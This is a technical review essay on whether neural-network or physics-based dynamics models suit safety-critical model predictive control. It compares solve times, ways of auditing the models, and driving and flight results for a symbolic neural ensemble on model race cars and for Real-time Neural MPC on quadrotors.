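# Neural versus analytic dynamics models in safety-critical control: what transparency costs in computation and verification

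## Dynamics models in predictive control and three meanings of transparency

In model predictive control (MPC), a computer optimises a short plan of future actions for a system, carries out the first action, and then plans again from the system's new state. Engineers use it in process plants, energy systems, robots and vehicles. The computer plans with a dynamics model, a function that gives the system's next state, or its rate of change, from its present state and inputs. Traditionally this is an analytic model, a set of equations whose terms and parameters have physical meaning. More recent controllers often use neural networks for part or all of the model.

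Replacing equations with neural networks affects how fast a controller can plan, which matters because it has to finish its plan before the machine needs it. The change also affects how far an outsider can check the model, which matters a lot when a mistake can hurt someone. Researchers disagree about how much speed to give up for a model that can be audited, partly because "transparent" can mean at least three different things.

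### A small race car

Liniger, Domahidi and Morari (2017), in *Optimization-Based Autonomous Racing of 1:43 Scale RC Cars*, describe controllers for radio-controlled cars that reach more than 3 metres per second and can drift through corners. Their model ignores pitch, roll and shifting loads and merges the left and right wheels, which is why engineers call it a bicycle model. Six numbers make up the state: the position $X, Y$, the heading $\varphi$, the forward and sideways velocities $v_x, v_y$, and the yaw rate $\omega$, which is how fast the heading turns. The controller has two inputs, the motor command $d$ and the steering angle $\delta$. With a dot for rate of change, the model is:

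$$\dot X = v_x\cos\varphi - v_y\sin\varphi, \qquad \dot Y = v_x\sin\varphi + v_y\cos\varphi, \qquad \dot\varphi = \omega$$

$$\dot v_x = \tfrac{1}{m}\left(F_{r,x} - F_{f,y}\sin\delta + m v_y\omega\right), \qquad \dot v_y = \tfrac{1}{m}\left(F_{r,y} + F_{f,y}\cos\delta - m v_x\omega\right)$$

$$\dot\omega = \tfrac{1}{I_z}\left(F_{f,y}\,l_f\cos\delta - F_{r,y}\,l_r\right)$$

The top line is geometry. The rest is Newton's laws, with mass $m$, rotational inertia $I_z$, and distances $l_f, l_r$ from the centre of gravity to the front and rear wheels. $F_{r,x}$ is the drive force at the rear wheel. The difficult part is the sideways tyre force, for which the model uses a simplified form of a formula due to Pacejka:

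$$F_{f,y} = D_f \sin\left(C_f \arctan(B_f\,\alpha_f)\right)$$

Here $\alpha_f$ is the slip angle, the angle between the direction the front wheel points and the direction it travels. The rear tyre has the same formula with its own constants. $B$, $C$ and $D$ set the shape of a curve that climbs steeply at small slip and then saturates, which a driver feels as a skid. A fuller version in *Efficient Real-World Autonomous Racing via Attenuated Residual Policy Optimization* (2026) multiplies the force by an explicit friction coefficient $\mu$, so a smaller $\mu$ represents a wet road. The Liniger model has 14 parameters, including those in the motor and drag terms inside $F_{r,x}$.

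### The control loop

The cars' controllers run at 50 Hz, so each control period lasts 20 milliseconds. Within it:

1. Sensors and an estimator supply the current state $\hat x$.
2. A solver looks for the sequence of motor and steering commands that gives the best predicted drive over the next $N$ steps, the horizon.
3. The controller sends the first pair of commands to the car.
4. At the next period it takes a new measurement and plans afresh, often with the old plan, shifted by one step, as its starting guess.

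In the notation of Reiter, Hoffmann and colleagues (2025), in *Synthesis of Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning*, lightly simplified, step 2 solves this problem:

$$\min_{x_0,\dots,x_N,\;u_0,\dots,u_{N-1}} \; V(x_N) + \sum_{k=0}^{N-1} \ell(x_k, u_k)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad x_0 = \hat x, \qquad x_{k+1} = F(x_k, u_k), \qquad h(x_k, u_k) \ge 0$$

The cost $\ell$ penalises distance from the racing line and jerky commands, $V$ scores the state at the end of the plan, and $h$ encodes limits such as the track edges and the steering range. The dynamics model enters through the middle constraint. $F$ computes the next state from the rates of change, in the simplest case by Euler's rule, which adds 20 milliseconds times the rate of change to the present state.

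The deadline is strict. *Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) points out that a late plan can only affect later steps. At 3 metres per second, the car travels six centimetres during each period of delay.

### Why the solver keeps asking for derivatives

Because the tyre curve bends, no formula gives the best plan directly, so the solver starts from a guess, replaces the model near that guess with a straight-line approximation, improves the plan, and repeats. The slopes of the approximation form the Jacobian, the table of first derivatives of each output with respect to each input. One entry, for instance, is how much the car's turning will speed up if it steers slightly harder. The solver must recompute these slopes at every step of the horizon for every new guess. For a horizon of $N$ steps, Salzmann, Kaufmann and colleagues (2022),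 in *Real-time Neural MPC*, count $N \times E$ evaluations of the model and $2 \times N \times E$ of its derivatives per round of improvement, where $E$ is the number of model calls per step. A 15-step plan with the common Runge–Kutta integration rule ($E = 4$) therefore takes 60 and 120 evaluations per round.

A crude way to get the slopes is to nudge each state and input up and down and rerun the model. With $n$ states and $m$ inputs this takes about $2(n+m)$ extra model runs per step, or 240 for the race car over 15 steps. Automatic differentiation avoids the nudging and gives exact derivatives. A program that computes the tyre force multiplies the slip angle by $B$, takes the arctangent, multiplies by $C$, takes the sine and multiplies by $D$. Each operation has a known derivative, and the chain rule multiplies them together:

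$$\frac{\partial F}{\partial \alpha} = D\cos\left(C\arctan(B\alpha)\right)\cdot C\cdot\frac{1}{1+(B\alpha)^2}\cdot B$$

Software such as CasADi, which most work in this area relies on, can store the operations as a symbolic graph, a record of every step in the formula that the software can inspect and differentiate. For a tyre, the resulting derivative is easy to interpret. At zero slip it equals $BCD$, the tyre's stiffness. At the peak of the force curve it is zero, and turning the wheel further adds no side force.

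Most entries in the full Jacobian are zero because each dynamics equation links only two neighbouring moments in the plan. With 15 Euler steps, the race car has 126 unknowns and 96 equations, so its Jacobian has 12,096 entries. Only 441 can be non-zero, a density of about 3.6 per cent. *Scaly* (Oancea and Jones, 2026) describes how tools use this sparsity. They first work out which entries can be non-zero, then group columns with no non-zero rows in common so that one pass recovers several columns.

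Some solvers also use the Hessian, the table of second derivatives, which describes how the slopes change. An exact Hessian makes the last part of the search much faster, but according to Reiter and colleagues it typically takes a lot of computation. Many controllers therefore use the Gauss–Newton approximation, which estimates the Hessian from first derivatives and adds almost no computation when the objective is a sum of squared errors.

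Two families of solver recur in this literature, interior-point methods and sequential quadratic programming (SQP). IPOPT, an open-source interior-point package described in COIN-OR's *Ipopt Documentation*, smooths the hard limits, solves the smoothed problem by Newton-type steps, and gradually removes the smoothing. COIN-OR recommends giving it exact second derivatives where possible, because they usually make it faster and more robust. SQP solves a series of simpler problems, each with a quadratic cost and linear constraints, and benefits more from a good starting guess. On fast machines, engineers often run only one round of SQP per control period, accepting a slightly worse plan so that it arrives on time. Liniger and colleagues ran a basic version of this scheme on their race cars.

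Sampling methods try many random plans and need no derivatives, so the argument over open derivatives mostly does not apply to them. They scale badly with the length of the horizon and the number of inputs.

### Putting networks in the model's place

A neural surrogate is a neural network trained to stand in for an analytic model, a simulator or the real system. Engineers want one for a few distinct reasons.

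Analytic models leave out some effects, such as aerodynamics and friction, that are hard to write as equations or take a lot of computation. Salzmann and colleagues capture such effects by adding a learned term to a simple physics model of a quadrotor. Their controller cut position error by up to 82 per cent compared with MPC without a neural network. This approach is also common in racing, where *Contextual Tuning of Model Predictive Control for Autonomous Racing* (2021) pairs the bicycle model with a correction learned from data.

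Tyre forces also depend strongly on the surface, and *BayesRace* (Jain, O'Kelly and colleagues, 2020) notes that a team must repeat the laborious fitting of tyre parameters whenever the track or the vehicle changes.

Networks can also help when a plant's equations are slow to solve. *Accelerating Full-Scale Nonlinear Model Predictive Control via Surrogate Dynamics Optimization* (Beja-Battais, Dupré and colleagues, 2026) plans the output of a nuclear reactor over 24 hours. Simulating the plant is the bottleneck, and a network approximates it with less computation. This reason hardly applies to a race car. In the benchmarks of Oancea and Jones, evaluating the model, objective and constraints with their derivatives took under 10 per cent of solver time for a four-state bicycle model. It took 33 to 45 per cent for a pendulum with a small neural model, and 97 to 99 per cent for a collision filter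 covering eight cars with a larger neural model. The three problems differ in more than their models, so these shares don't isolate the effect of using a network, but they suggest that a network can raise evaluation from a small share of solver time to nearly all of it.

A neural ensemble combines several networks. The example that matters most here comes from Spotorno, Wagner and Fröhlich (2026), in *White-Box Neural Ensemble for Vehicular Plasticity*, who trained eight specialists, each for one combination of conditions such as grip, mass and drag, and then froze them. Geometry still supplies the position and heading, while the networks $\Psi_i$ supply the accelerations as a weighted average:

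$$(\dot v_x, \dot v_y, \dot\omega) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i\,\Psi_i(x,u), \qquad w_i \ge 0, \quad \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i = 1$$

A routine called the governor sets the weights $w_i$ from recent measurements. If the road turns wet, the governor shifts weight towards specialists trained for low grip, without retraining any network. The networks' appeal in this study is this ability to adapt, because their training data came from the six-state bicycle model and they can't capture anything its equations leave out.

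### Three things "transparent" can mean

Nghiem, Drgoňa and colleagues (2023), in *Physics-Informed Machine Learning for Modeling and Control of Dynamical Systems*, use "white-box" in the usual way, for models built from physical principles, and count plain neural networks as black boxes. Spotorno and colleagues use "white-box" in their title for an ensemble of neural networks. Both uses are defensible because they refer to different properties.

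Structural transparency means that an auditor can inspect every operation and derivative and trace each to its source. The symbolic ensemble has this property. Its Jacobian is the weighted average of the specialists' Jacobians, so software can calculate how much of any entry came from the wet-road network and trace that contribution back through individual multiplications.

Semantic interpretability means that a person can say what a term or parameter means physically. The ensemble lacks it, as Spotorno and colleagues acknowledge. Each of its eight specialists has three hidden layers of 64 units, which gives 65,536 weights in total between hidden layers alone, and no engineer can say what any one of them stands for. The bicycle model is far more interpretable. It predicts velocity as a named quantity, so an engineer can write a speed limit directly into the constraints, an advantage that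 Reiter and colleagues stress for physical models generally. Some of its parameters are easier to interpret than others, since mass can be weighed, whereas $B$ and $C$ are shape constants fitted to measured tyre curves. Once an engineer compiles the bicycle model into machine code, the running program no longer has a graph to inspect, but $\mu$ still means the same thing, so the controller has semantic interpretability without structural transparency at run time.

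Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a stated property holds for all inputs in a stated set, for example that predicted yaw rate stays below some bound at every permitted speed and steering angle. It doesn't require readable weights or, in principle, a person who understands the model. One standard tool is a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls along every path of the controlled system and so proves that the system settles down. The ensemble's output always stays within the range its specialists span, because it is a weighted average. This doesn't guarantee that the specialists are right, or that the car stays stable while the governor changes the weights, and Spotorno and colleagues leave the stability proof to future work. They call the specialists "pre-verified", but they support this with a small average error and simulation results, which are tests rather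 than proof. Knowing what every symbol in the bicycle model means also doesn't prove that a controller built on it will keep the car on the track.

### Two costs, four positions

Transparency can require more computation time and more verification effort, which researchers measure separately. The added computation recurs in every control period and takes milliseconds. Verification happens mainly before deployment and takes hours of computation and expert work, sometimes without producing an answer. The best-known figure, the 72- to 102-fold slowdown that Spotorno and colleagues measured against compiled physics models, covers only computation time. The two can also change independently. For example, compiling a network may greatly shorten the solve without changing the mathematical function to be verified.

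Researchers take four approaches, depending on which property they prioritise. Spotorno and colleagues keep the whole ensemble as a symbolic graph while the controller runs, so that an auditor can trace every derivative the solver used. Salzmann and colleagues evaluate the network in fast machine-learning software outside the solver and pass in only its values and derivatives. Others keep the physical equations as the model and learn only their coefficients, as with Deep Dynamics, a race-car network discussed in *Verifying Physics-Informed Neural Network Fidelity using Classical Fisher Information* (2026). A fourth group treats the network as a black box and relies on proofs about its behaviour or on a trusted safeguard, much as Beja-Battais and colleagues re-optimise every network-made plan in the original reactor model before anyone uses it.

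## The case for keeping the neural ensemble symbolic at run time

Spotorno and colleagues give up far more speed than the other groups. Their controller never compiles its networks into machine code, and works through the symbolic graph whenever the solver needs a derivative. In their February 2026 measurements, a single plan took about half a second on a desktop processor, while the car needs a new plan every 20 milliseconds. They wanted to find out how much computation the most transparent version of the controller would need, and they don't present it as ready for use.

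### What an auditor would gain

Certification under ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, favours models that an assessor can analyse. Fast controllers usually get their speed by compiling the model with tools such as acados and L4CasADi, so the assessor needs reason to believe that the compiled program matches the original model. Manufacturers provide this by qualifying the tool, which means collecting evidence that it is reliable enough for the job, and by making builds reproducible, so that anyone who repeats the process gets the same program. This evidence concerns how the program was built. It helps little in tracing which operations produced a particular derivative at a particular moment, because the running program is a binary that people can't practically read.

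When a controller plans directly from the symbolic graph, the solver uses the same graph that the auditor reads. The auditor therefore doesn't have to trust a translation of the model, and can trace every entry in the Jacobian to named specialists.

Keeping the ensemble symbolic could help investigators find the source of a prediction error. Suppose a car runs wide in a wet bend, and the log shows that the controller overestimated the car's response to steering. The investigators would check the derivative of yaw acceleration with respect to steering angle. Say it was 34, and the governor had given a weight of 0.7 to a dry-road specialist whose derivative was 40 and 0.3 to a wet-road specialist whose derivative was 20. The dry-road specialist then contributed 28 of the 34, so the investigators would know that the governor was still favouring it on a wet road and could look into why. With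 one large network trained on both surfaces, they would have the 34 but could not break it down by specialist.

The breakdown doesn't strictly require a symbolic graph, because a controller with eight separately compiled specialists could log the same 28 and 6. With the graph, the auditor can also check, operation by operation, that 40 is the derivative of the dry-road network. However, the authors concede that these operations depend on thousands of weights with no physical meaning. They suggest replacing the networks with Kolmogorov–Arnold networks, which learn a separate curve for each connection, in the hope that people could interpret the result.

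Freezing the specialists should also make auditing easier. If a controller retrains its network while driving, earlier test results may no longer apply to it. Here only the eight mixing weights change, so tests of a specialist remain valid for that specialist. Spotorno and Fröhlich (2026) set out the wider programme behind this design in *Position*. In their August revision, they hypothesize that adding or replacing one specialist would leave less to re-examine, and they don't claim that the design automatically complies with any standard.

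### How the ensemble produces a derivative

Spotorno and colleagues chose the specialists' operating conditions greedily, adding each new one where the existing library did worst, and settled on eight to limit memory and computation. Random samples of the car's state often miss the skids where the tyre curve bends. The training data therefore also include "chirp" runs, in which commands that oscillate at a changing frequency push the simulated tyres to high slip.

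The networks use the smooth tanh function between layers and were trained in two stages. Adam, a standard optimiser, reduced the typical error to about 0.05, and L-BFGS, which also uses curvature information, then reduced it to about 0.000004. A small penalty during training discouraged predictions that break basic kinematic relations.

While the car drives, the governor has to work out which mixture of specialists fits the road. Cars rarely measure the rates of change that the model predicts, so the governor uses the differences between successive states. It keeps the last 20 of these, which cover 0.4 seconds, and looks for the weights that would have predicted them best:

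$$\min_{w}\ \sum_{k}\Big\| x_k - x_{k-1} - \Delta t\sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i\,\Psi_i(x_{k-1},u_{k-1})\Big\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad w_i\ge 0,\quad \sum_{i=1}^{8} w_i=1$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the 20-millisecond control period. This least-squares problem has only eight unknowns and is convex, so every local minimum is also a global minimum.

The differences are noisy. If one velocity reading is wrong by 0.01 metres per second, the implied acceleration over 20 milliseconds is wrong by 0.5 metres per second squared. Fitting 20 samples together averages some of this out, and the governor then smooths the weights as well. If the published smoothing constant of 0.1 is the share given to each new estimate, the rule is:

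$$\bar w_k = 0.1\,w_k + 0.9\,\bar w_{k-1}$$

Under this rule, 35 per cent of an old setting's influence remains after 0.2 seconds and 12 per cent after 0.4 seconds. Heavier smoothing would resist noise better, but the car would drive for longer with the wrong model of the road. The authors tuned the window and the smoothing by trial and error and left a formal sensitivity analysis to later work.

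The governor can also distinguish wet roads from dry ones only when the car is turning. On a straight at steady speed, the side forces are close to zero, so the wet-road and dry-road specialists predict nearly the same motion and the measurements contain little information about grip. Estimating friction directly would involve the same difficulty.

Averaging a wet-road model and a dry-road model may sound physically dubious, but for the bicycle model it works well. With an explicit friction coefficient, the sideways acceleration has the form

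$$\dot v_y = \frac{\mu}{m}\,g(x,u) - v_x\omega$$

where $g$ collects the tyre curves. The weights sum to one, so a mixture of specialists has the same form, with $\mu/m$ replaced by the weighted average of $\mu_i/m_i$. Equal weights on specialists for $\mu = 1$ and $\mu = 0.5$, with the same mass, give exactly the sideways acceleration at $\mu = 0.75$. Spotorno and Fröhlich recommend spreading the weights over several specialists only where the mixture has a defensible interpretation, and varying grip seems to be such a case.

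Changing friction, mass and drag together is harder. In this model they enter the equations through four combinations, $1/m$, $\mu/m$, $C_d/m$ and $\mu/I_z$, where $C_d$ is the drag coefficient. One set of weights has to match all four, which is possible only if the new vehicle lies within the range the eight specialists span.

Tracing derivatives to specialists has a weakness, because different sets of weights can give the same predictions. Eight weights that sum to one have seven free values, but the fit has to match only four combinations of them. In the wet-bend example, another set might have produced the same 34 with less of it from the dry-road specialist, so the split of 28 and 6 depends partly on which set the governor's fit returned. The auditor can still see what the controller did, but the weights are less reliable evidence of what kind of road the car was on.

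The controller holds the governor's weights fixed while it computes a plan, so the solver doesn't need to differentiate through the governor, and the ensemble's Jacobian stays a weighted average of its members' Jacobians. However, the plan assumes that the road stays the same for the next 0.3 seconds.

The controller stores all of this with CasADi's scalar expressions. *CasADi* (Andersson, Gillis and colleagues, 2018) describes these as graphs in which each node is an input, a constant, an operation on one number (such as a sine) or an operation on two (such as a product). When a user requests a derivative, CasADi builds new expressions in the same form, so the Jacobian is also a graph that an auditor can inspect. To evaluate a graph, CasADi sorts the operations into a workable order and runs them one at a time in a virtual machine, a program that interprets them. It can also turn the graph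 into C code, which can run significantly faster after compilation, but Spotorno and colleagues deliberately don't use that option.

Each call to the eight networks adds about 131,000 operations to the graph, because each weight between two hidden layers requires a multiplication and roughly one addition. Scalar graphs repeat the model for every step of the horizon, as Oancea and Jones point out, so a 15-step plan requires nearly two million operations, not counting derivatives. An auditor can inspect any single operation but would need software to check them all.

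The interpreter that evaluates the symbolic model will be a compiled program, and so is much of the controller. CasADi is written in C++, and the solver and its linear algebra also run as machine code. An auditor can therefore avoid trusting a compiled binary only for the dynamics model. This still has some value, because the interpreter stays the same from one model to the next. A manufacturer could examine it once, whereas compiled model code changes whenever the manufacturer replaces a specialist network.

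### The time to compute a plan

For the timing test, Spotorno and colleagues simulated two model cars, the 1:10-scale F1TENTH and the 1:43-scale ORCA. They compared the symbolic ensemble with a compiled bicycle model that accepts friction and other parameters as inputs. With each model, the controller planned 15 steps of 20 milliseconds, using IPOPT with the MA57 linear solver on an Intel Core i7-14700 desktop processor. The table gives 95 per cent intervals for the mean solve time over 100 random seeds.

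| Car | Compiled physics | Symbolic ensemble | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1TENTH (1:10) | 7.20–7.56 ms | 518–552 ms | 72 times |
| ORCA (1:43) | 4.69–5.82 ms | 530–572 ms | 102 times |

The ensemble takes about the same time on both cars. The slowdown is greater on ORCA mainly because the physics model solves faster there.

A mean solve time of about 535 milliseconds is roughly 27 control periods, during which the car would travel 80 centimetres at 1.5 metres per second, the target speed in the driving tests. The plan covers only 15 periods, or 0.3 seconds, so even its last step would be out of date before the solver finished. Running the solver in the background would therefore not be enough. The paper suggests an asynchronous design, in which the governor updates the weights without waiting for the solver, but acknowledges that this might mean giving up strict auditability.

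The solver would have to run about 27 times faster to finish within one period. If the governor takes its 7.3 milliseconds first, 12.7 remain and the solver would have to run 42 times faster. The authors think pruning the networks could shrink the graph tenfold, but even if the solve time fell in proportion, it would still be about 54 milliseconds. These times are averages, and a controller has to meet its deadline every time. Spotorno and Fröhlich write that any claim that a system can run at control rate should be backed by measuring its worst-case delay on the target hardware, which for a car would be an embedded processor. As of December 2026, the authors do not appear to have published a real-time version or a trial on a physical car.

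Evaluating the model and its derivatives takes almost all of the solve time. On F1TENTH, Spotorno and colleagues report about 588 milliseconds for this, or 96 per cent of the total, and 9 milliseconds for linear algebra. These figures don't quite match the table, where the mean solve time and its whole 95 per cent interval are below 588 milliseconds. Profiling may have slowed the program down, or the profiled solves may have been unusually slow, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The profiled figures imply a total of about 612 milliseconds, which would make the slowdown about 83 times instead of 72. That makes no practical difference to a controller this far from its deadline.

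The Jacobian density was about 3.6 per cent for both cars, and the authors attribute much of the delay to evaluating dense networks to fill such a sparse matrix. But their comparison replaces both equations with networks and compiled code with an interpreted graph, so the ratio doesn't show how much of the slowdown comes from transparency.

Adapting to a new road takes much less computation than planning. After a simulated change in friction from 1.0 to 1.25, the governor needed 7.3 milliseconds to find new weights, while recompiling the physics model with the new friction took about 752. But engineers don't need to recompile, because a physics model that accepts friction as an input can take a new value in about 0.01 milliseconds. That figure appears to cover only the update, whereas the governor's fit does the equivalent of both estimating the friction and updating the model. A fair comparison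 would include the time needed to estimate friction, which the paper doesn't report.

The 7.3 milliseconds also exclude the time spent waiting for data. The governor's window still contains samples from the old surface for 0.4 seconds after a change, and smoothing delays the new weights further. With well-trained networks, the car took 0.8 seconds to recover from a loss of grip, long enough to travel more than a metre at the target speed.

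### Driving in paused time

Since the solver is too slow to control a car in real time, the closed-loop tests pause simulated time while it computes. All the controllers act on equally fresh measurements, and the results show how well each would perform if computation took no time. The tests use the ORCA car on a track with tight bends, which magnify small prediction errors. The target moves along the centreline at a constant 1.5 metres per second, even where the car lacks the grip to follow it.

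Spotorno and colleagues compared the governor with a controller that doesn't adapt under two sudden changes. In one, friction dropped to 0.5. In the other, the same drop in friction came with a 20 per cent rise in mass and a 40 per cent rise in drag. They repeated the tests with four kinds of specialist: the exact physical equations, which were the most accurate and set a ceiling on performance; the same equations with random noise; networks after both stages of training; and networks after the first stage only. The table gives the position error after each change, first without adaptation and then with it.

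| Specialists | Friction only | Mitigation | Friction, mass and drag | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact equations | 12.1 → 6.2 cm | 97.5% | 57.8 → 28.8 cm | 55.9% |
| Equations with noise | 11.3 → 6.5 cm | 90.4% | 57.7 → 32.0 cm | 49.8% |
| Fully trained networks | 9.3 → 7.6 cm | 50.8% | 48.7 → 39.6 cm | 21.4% |
| Partly trained networks | 285 → 112 cm | 62.0% | 265 → 98 cm | 64.5% |

The paper's main measure, mitigation, is the share of the error above 6.02 centimetres that adaptation removes. That baseline was the error with exact equations before the change. In the friction-only test with exact equations, the excess fell from 6.1 centimetres to 0.15, a mitigation of 97.5 per cent. The paper's text puts the remaining degradation at 12.9 per cent, but its tabulated errors give 2.5. When the initial excess is small, mitigation can make a modest improvement look large. For both changes,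 adaptation cut the total error by about half with exact equations and by just under a fifth with fully trained networks.

Spotorno and colleagues write that full training closes the gap to the ideal equations. That is fair when the fully trained networks are compared with the partly trained ones, whose errors exceed a metre. In the friction-only test, their position error is also close to that of the equations, at 7.6 centimetres against 6.2. But the networks gained much less from adaptation than the equations did, and after the compound change they were still 40 centimetres from the target, equivalent to about 17 metres on a full-size road. Some of this error may come from the car falling behind a target that ignores grip, so the car did not necessarily leave the track.

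With exact equations, the compound change still left an error of 29 centimetres. This version contains no networks, so network error can't explain that. The authors attribute the weaker result to a library that doesn't fully cover simultaneous changes in friction, mass and drag. More specialists might help, but they would make the graph larger and the solve slower.

The results also show that a specialist's average error is a poor guide to how well it will control the car. The random noise in the second row is about as large as the typical error of the partly trained networks, yet the car stayed within 6.5 centimetres of the target with the noisy equations and strayed by 112 centimetres with the networks. Random errors tend to cancel over a plan and over the governor's 20 samples, but a network makes the same error whenever the car returns to the same state. The authors found that the partly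 trained networks consistently underestimated sideways slip. Even the fully trained networks, whose average error is roughly 12,000 times smaller than the noise, benefited less from adaptation than the noisy equations did. The authors don't explain why, but the networks may fit most of the training data almost perfectly and be less accurate in the skids that follow a loss of grip.

When nothing changed, the governor did little harm. With fully trained networks, adaptation reduced the position error from 4.1 to 3.9 centimetres but raised the error in sideways velocity from 0.063 to 0.071 metres per second. This matters because a governor that kept reacting to noise could make a car perform worse on an ordinary dry road.

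None of these driving results depends on keeping the networks symbolic, because compiled copies would give the same derivatives, apart from rounding, and therefore the same plans. The improvement in driving comes from mixing specialists, which a compiled controller can also do, so it does not justify the slow symbolic solver, although Spotorno and colleagues argue that it does. Only better auditing could justify the slower solver, and the study does not test whether auditors with access to the symbolic graph find faults that other auditors miss.

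The driving tests also lack the most relevant competitor, an adaptive physics controller. The simulated car obeys the bicycle model, so a controller that estimated friction, mass and drag for that model would be using exactly the right equations. It might still estimate them badly from noisy data, but these tests can't show whether it would. The paper describes physics models as brittle when vehicles differ in ways the model leaves out, but its simulation changes only parameters that the bicycle model already contains. The version with exact equations, which is the closest to an adaptive physics controller, did better than the fully trained networks after both changes.

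Spotorno and Fröhlich describe a more demanding test for a car that moves from dry asphalt to a slippery patch. It should include sensor noise, different grip under different wheels, tyres not represented in the library, gradual changes in friction, and faults that resemble a change of road. They would also compare the ensemble with several other methods, including older estimators that run several physical models in parallel and weight each by how well it predicts the measurements. They think these estimators may remain the better choice where reliable physical models exist.

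## The case for compiling the network and passing only derivatives to the solver

Whether a network sits in a symbolic graph or a compiled library, the solver receives only numerical values for the accelerations the network predicts at each point of the plan and for the slopes of those predictions. Engineers who compile their networks conclude that the network can run in whatever software evaluates it fastest, usually PyTorch, the machine-learning library in which they trained it. An auditor would then examine the trained network and the tools that turn it into running code, instead of tracing operations inside each solve.

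### What the solver needs from the network

In each round of SQP, the solver holds a guess $(\bar x, \bar u)$ at the plan and looks for small corrections to it. The dynamics enter through one linear equation per planning step:

$$\Delta x_{k+1} = A_k\,\Delta x_k + B_k\,\Delta u_k + F(\bar x_k,\bar u_k) - \bar x_{k+1}$$

$A_k$ contains the derivatives of the predicted next state with respect to the present state, and $B_k$ contains those with respect to the inputs. For the race car, $A_k$ has 36 entries and $B_k$ has 12, and the last two terms add a vector of six numbers. The solver needs nothing else about the dynamics in that round, unless it also uses second derivatives.

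In 2022 and 2023, Salzmann and colleagues turned this into a method, Real-time Neural MPC. Before each round, PyTorch computes the network's value $g$, its Jacobian $J$ and, if wanted, its Hessian $H$ at every point $\bar z = (\bar x, \bar u)$ of the current plan. The solver receives them as constants in a local approximation:

$$g(z) \approx g(\bar z) + J(\bar z)(z-\bar z) + \tfrac12 (z-\bar z)^\top H(\bar z)(z-\bar z)$$

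The first-order version drops the last term. A simple physics model stays in CasADi, and the solver adds the approximation to it.

The approximation reduces the number of times the network has to run. With the Runge–Kutta rule, a 10-step plan would ordinarily need 40 evaluations of the network and 80 of its derivatives. Real-time Neural MPC runs the network only at the 10 planning points and uses the approximation in between.

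PyTorch also stacks the 10 points as the rows of a matrix, so each layer processes the whole batch with one matrix multiplication instead of 10 small ones, and processors multiply matrices very efficiently. CasADi has no comparable routines for large networks and can't run them on a graphics processor (GPU).

The approximation introduces a small error. Suppose the network has learned that drag slows a drone by $0.1v^2$. At 10 metres per second the drag is 10 and its slope is 2, so the first-order version predicts 11 at 10.5 metres per second, while the true value is 11.025. Halving the change in speed would cut the error to a quarter. On fast machines the planning steps are short, so the state changes little from one point to the next.

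The method runs one SQP iteration per control period and does most of the computation before the new measurement arrives. PyTorch evaluates the network along the previous plan, and acados, an open-source package of fast MPC solvers, assembles the problem. Only the solve happens after the measurement arrives.

### Timings and flights

Salzmann and colleagues compared the method with what they call a naive build, in which CasADi stores the network's weights and operations in its own graph. The symbolic ensemble stores its networks in much the same way, but its controller interprets the graph, whereas acados compiles it in the naive build. The table gives the average time per plan for a simulated quadrotor on one processor core.

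| Hidden layers × units | Naive build | Real-time Neural MPC |
|---|---|---|
| No network | 1.0 ms | 1.0 ms |
| 1 × 12 | 1.6 ms | 1.8 ms |
| 2 × 18 | 2.1 ms | 2.1 ms |
| 3 × 32 | 8.2 ms | 2.2 ms |
| 4 × 64 | 35.9 ms | 2.3 ms |
| 5 × 128 | 178.7 ms | 3.2 ms |

For very small networks, the naive build is just as good. But it takes about 16 times as long as the batched version with four layers of 64 units, and about 56 times as long with five layers of 128 units. The two versions tracked the course to within about a millimetre of each other, so the local approximation did not noticeably reduce tracking accuracy.

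The largest network wasn't the most accurate, however. On a circle at 12 metres per second, the tracking error was 29 millimetres with five layers, 23 with four and 333 with no network. A naive build of the four-layer network would still have missed a 20-millisecond deadline, but the 56-fold gap is for the five-layer network, which would have been the worse choice for this task.

A second test measured only speed, on a toy system with one position, one velocity and a 10-step plan. It ran on the main processor of a Jetson Xavier NX, a small computer for robots.

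| Hidden layers × units | Naive build | Real-time Neural MPC |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 16 | 403 plans per second | 148 |
| 5 × 16 | 280 | 118 |
| 12 × 32 | 66 | 85 |
| 2 × 128 | 20 | 135 |
| 5 × 128 | 6 | 102 |

The last network has about 67,000 parameters, roughly as many as the symbolic ensemble's eight specialists combined. Planning for a car is a harder optimisation problem than planning for this toy system, so 102 plans per second is closer to an upper limit on a car's planning rate than a forecast of it.

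The paper's headline figure is that the method can run models over 4,000 times larger at 50 plans per second, but this requires the Jetson's GPU. On the Jetson's main processor, the factor is about 60. The GPU was slower than the main processor for every network in the table, and was faster only for much larger ones. *CusADi2* (2026) found a similar threshold for conventional robot models, where GPU code was faster than an idealised ordinary processor only from about 64 simultaneous evaluations, far more than a single plan of 10 or 20 steps needs.

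For the real flights, Salzmann and colleagues used a network with three layers of 32 units and ran the controller on a Jetson on the drone. On a circle at up to 10 metres per second, adding the network to the physics model cut the average error from 321 millimetres to 59, a reduction of 82 per cent, which is the paper's headline figure. On a faster figure-eight, the error fell from 359 millimetres to 117, or 67 per cent. With the naive build of the same network, the drone crashed on both courses because the solver took too long.

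This crash matters for the argument about audits because the build that was easier to inspect, the naive one, was also the dangerous one on that computer. A faster computer might have prevented the crash, since a similar network took only 8.2 milliseconds in the desktop test.

The flights also included a Gaussian process, a statistical model that interpolates between stored data points. Its error was 66 millimetres on the circle, almost as low as the network's, but 260 millimetres on the figure-eight. Part of that difference may be because the Gaussian process corrected only straight-line acceleration, while the network also corrected rotation.

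Kübel, Krauss and colleagues (2026) have since used Real-time Neural MPC as a baseline in *Energy-based Regularization for Learning Residual Dynamics in Neural MPC*, where they flew a robot with tilting rotors. It reduced the mean position error from 12.8 to 8.1 centimetres when the robot held set poses, and from 15.9 to 12.7 centimetres when it flew a circle. When they then penalised the network during training for corrections that added energy to the predicted motion, the error on the circle fell to 10.7 centimetres and the error at set poses stayed about the same. Their network had a single layer of 32 units and they don't report solve times, so the flights are better evidence for the value of learned corrections than for the need for batching.

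### L4CasADi

A local approximation works poorly with some solvers. IPOPT, for instance, may test a step by evaluating the model some distance from the current guess, where the approximation no longer matches the network. In the acados forum thread *Is it possible to formulate OCP with a neural model*, Muhammad described this problem for a network in the cost function. The developer of L4CasADi replied that he had started that new tool "because of these exact shortcomings".

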